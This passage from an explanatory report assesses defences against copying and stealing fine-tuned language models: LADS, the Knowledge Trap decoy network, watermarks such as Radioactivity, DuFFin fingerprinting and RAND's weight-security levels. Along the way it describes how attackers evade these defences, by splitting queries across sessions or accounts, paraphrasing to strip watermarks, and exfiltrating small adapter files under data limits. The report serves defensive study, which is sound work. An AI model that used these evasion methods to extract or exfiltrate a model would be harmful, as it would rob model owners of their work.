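The copies still made 56% to 81% of the gains they would have made without LADS. A different attacker might have lost less, because LADS mainly removed the variety among answers to the ten wordings of each question in the training data. An attacker could keep that variety by sending all ten wordings from one account, since LADS guarantees independent answers within an account. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it would be hard to work out how the service groups its questions. However, an attacker could guess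 how it groups simple rewordings.

LADS also has little effect unless nearly all the randomness is shared. In a test with a million generated images and 50 accounts, sharing 70% of the randomness and grouping 70% of the requests correctly raised the copy's error score only from 8.5 to 9.2. Perfect sharing and grouping raised it to 29.8. LADS cannot protect a classifier that always returns its top answer, since there is no randomness to share. Its main drawback is that legitimate users with many accounts, such as researchers running large evaluations, would get less varied answers.

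### Traps that waste queries

Dai and Dong's defence, Knowledge Trap, targets attackers who take their next question from terms in earlier answers, as QEDKS does. The owner prepares a network of 1,500 true facts of little use, such as the ancient theory that bodily humours cause disease. The service gives each query a suspicion score, which rises with the query's length, with words such as "define" and "explain", and with the number of queries in the session. Once the score passes 0.6, the service adds a sentence to each answer that mentions one of the useless topics. An attacker who asks about that topic gets a correct answer that leads to three more.

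The table compares defences against an attacker who sent 500 queries to GPT-4.1. Agreement is an average over five sets of medical, financial and legal questions.

| Defence | Copy's agreement with the target | Loss for honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| PRADA query detection | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| DRW watermark | 43.1% | 4.8% |
| Errors added to outputs | 42.6% | 2.1% |
| HoneypotNet, an earlier trap | 42.4% | 1.5% |
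| Knowledge Trap | 37.8% | 0.0% |

Knowledge Trap did best, but splitting the queries over several sessions largely defeated it. On medical questions, it lowered agreement by 8.2 points when the attacker used one session, by 5.1 with two, by 2.5 with ten and by 1.1 with 20. The last figure varied by 1.4 points between runs, so the trap may have had no effect there. It also had little effect on attackers who had prepared their questions in advance. It did work against attackers who tried to discard irrelevant answers, because they also discarded useful ones, which made their copies worse.

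The zero in the last column comes from 8,242 exam-style questions, none of which the service flagged. Real customers may behave differently. For heavy legitimate users, 95% of suspicion scores were at or below 0.57, close to the threshold of 0.6. If the service wrongly flagged a doctor, its answers would include references to obsolete medicine. The score also depends on the attacker's total number of queries, which a real owner wouldn't know and would have to replace with a fixed number.

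### Proving that someone made a copy

A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it could help an owner to prove it. The benchmark tested three watermarks, including one called Radioactivity. The target uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select a quarter of its vocabulary, then adds 2 to the logits of the selected tokens. If those tokens would otherwise have had a 25% share of the probability, their share becomes

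0.25e² / (0.25e² + 0.75) = 71%

A copy trained on enough of this text may learn the same preferences, and the owner can use the key to test for them. The test gives a p-value, the probability of finding preferences at least this strong in a model not trained on watermarked text. The table shows results for copies trained on ordinary answers and for copies trained on watermarked ones.

| Attack | Ordinary answers | Watermarked answers |
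|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

The watermark made no useful difference. The copy trained on ordinary answers got practically the same values for QEDKS as the watermarked copy, so something other than the watermark must have caused them, even though they look like overwhelming proof. An owner who relied on this test could accuse someone whose model has no watermark.

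The other two watermarks also left no convincing trace. ADFP gave no signal for two of the attacks and almost none for QEDKS. GINSEW's signal was never more than about 3 × 10^-20 times the noise, with or without the watermark. Light training may again explain the results for SeqKD and SODA, but not those for QEDKS. Copies built on the target's own base might inherit a mark more easily, since related models seem to pick up each other's traits, but the benchmark didn't test that.

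Attackers can also try to remove a watermark by rewriting the answers before training. The benchmark tested a paraphrasing program and translation into French and back. There was little watermark to remove, so the tests are more useful for showing how much rewriting harms the attacker's results. Paraphrasing lowered SeqKD's accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points and cut its similarity to the target by more than half. Translation lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 11.4 points.

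The tenth defence, DuFFin, needs no watermark. The owner asks a suspected copy 508 multiple-choice questions and counts how often it agrees with the target. The copies made by SeqKD and SODA agreed on about 25% of the questions, and QEDKS's copy on 47%. An unrelated Mistral model agreed on 36%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a separate model from the target's developer, agreed on 71%. Private models built on public bases would raise the same problem, because two independently developed products on one base will give many of the same answers. A useful test has to find traces of the private layers, not just the base.

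### Stealing the stored weights

All of these defences are designed for an attacker who can only ask the model questions. Someone who breaks into the owner's computers, or works there, may be able to take the weights directly. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal the weights of a leading AI model. These include stolen passwords, forgotten backups, bribed employees and physical break-ins, as well as model extraction and distillation. RAND also defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

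| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Staff use the weights only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that limits outgoing data |
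| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND wrote this guidance for models that take up terabytes. It covers how to secure fine-tuning, for example when staff or customers fine-tune a secret model, but it doesn't treat the resulting change as a separate asset. Some of the advice doesn't apply to an adapter on a public base.

Limits on outgoing data are the clearest example. For SL3, RAND suggests limiting a server that holds the weights to sending out 400 kilobytes an hour, or 1% of the weights' size in a year. The table shows how long various files would take to send at 400 kilobytes an hour. The third adapter is the one Hu and colleagues trained for GPT-3. The compressed difference uses one bit per weight, as in one of the storage methods for fully fine-tuned models.

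| File | Size | Time at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues' adapter, at 16 bits per number | 0.26 MB | 39 minutes |
| Yao and colleagues' adapter | 10.2 MB | 26 hours |
| GPT-3 adapter, rank 4 | 35 MB | 3.6 days |
| Compressed difference for a model with 7 billion weights | 875 MB | 3 months |
| All the weights of that model, at 16 bits | 14 GB | 4 years |
| A frontier model | 1 TB | 285 years |

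The percentage limit is also too high to stop someone from copying out an adapter. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, so a limit of 1% a year would let out enough data for a hundred 35-megabyte adapters. RAND also suggests that approved researchers could each receive a gigabyte of output a month, which is enough for 28 adapters.

RAND advises owners who limit outgoing data to leave a large margin, because thieves may be able to compress the weights. It adds that 1% of a model's weights may not be useful to a thief, and that these limits could stop working if much smaller models became dangerous. When the base is public, a fraction of 1% can be all a thief needs. Limiting outgoing data to 1% of a 10-megabyte adapter per year would hardly be practical, because it would allow only about 100 kilobytes, or roughly 50 pages of plain text.

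RAND's suggested interface for fine-tuning could also expose an adapter. It would let trusted researchers send vectors into the model and receive the final layer's results, along with gradients for training. That may be reasonable when the whole model is secret, but when the base is public, the interface would give researchers values much like those Xie and colleagues used to copy an adapter.

Measures that don't depend on file size, such as encryption, tracking every copy and running the adapter in a TEE, should protect an adapter just as well as they protect a whole model. Reducing the number of people with access may matter most, because an adapter can be small enough to attach to an email. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, imagined 50 employees who each have a 98% chance of not leaking the weights.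 If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With five such employees, it would be about 90%.

A start-up may find even SL3 difficult, because RAND's measures for that level include giving no outside service access to the weights, and many companies rent their computers from a hosting firm. SL2 is easier to reach, but it isn't meant to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

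Small files also make side channels more worrying. Many experts think side channels leak data too slowly to reveal a whole large model, but an adapter could have thousands of times fewer numbers to recover.

RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the five levels to the techniques that developers use to build and improve models. These techniques are compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so the report recommends dividing up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. An adapter is also compact, but it is a file, so its owner could combine the central storage that RAND recommends for weights with the strict division of access that it recommends for techniques.

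### Choices when building the model

Owners can also make theft less rewarding by changing how they build the product.

Keeping the base secret has been tested only indirectly, so its value against copying is unclear. Secrecy could plausibly delay someone who has stolen an adapter file, which is useless without the right base. However, the dimensions of the adapter's matrices narrow down the candidates, and adapters often come with a settings file that names the base. A thief could also try likely bases one by one without querying the owner's model.

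Training more of the weights has clearer benefits. It makes a private output layer much harder to solve for, and a thief has to take a much larger file. But customers can still train copies of a fully fine-tuned model, and the owner can no longer protect just a small adapter inside the TEE and leave a public base outside it. An owner who installs models on customers' devices may therefore be better off training fewer of the weights.

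Keeping valuable data outside the model is a plausible but less tested defence against weight theft. A law firm could store its case files in a database and let the model look up only the documents each user is allowed to see. A thief who took the adapter would then get none of the files. The firm could also change or withdraw a document without retraining the model. This works for facts and documents, but not for a skill such as drafting a contract, which the model has to learn. Users might also extract the documents through their questions. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* notes that other researchers have studied this risk separately.

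### Contracts and official action

Owners can forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models. Reuters reported in November 2026 that distillation is common and not itself illegal, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors. Such terms are most useful against a known business with something to lose, and much less useful against someone using false names. The poor results for watermarks also suggest that a breach would often be hard to prove.

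Governments have become involved in large, cross-border cases of suspected copying. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. A small company that suspects a foreign rival of copying its model may therefore struggle to get help from the rival's government.
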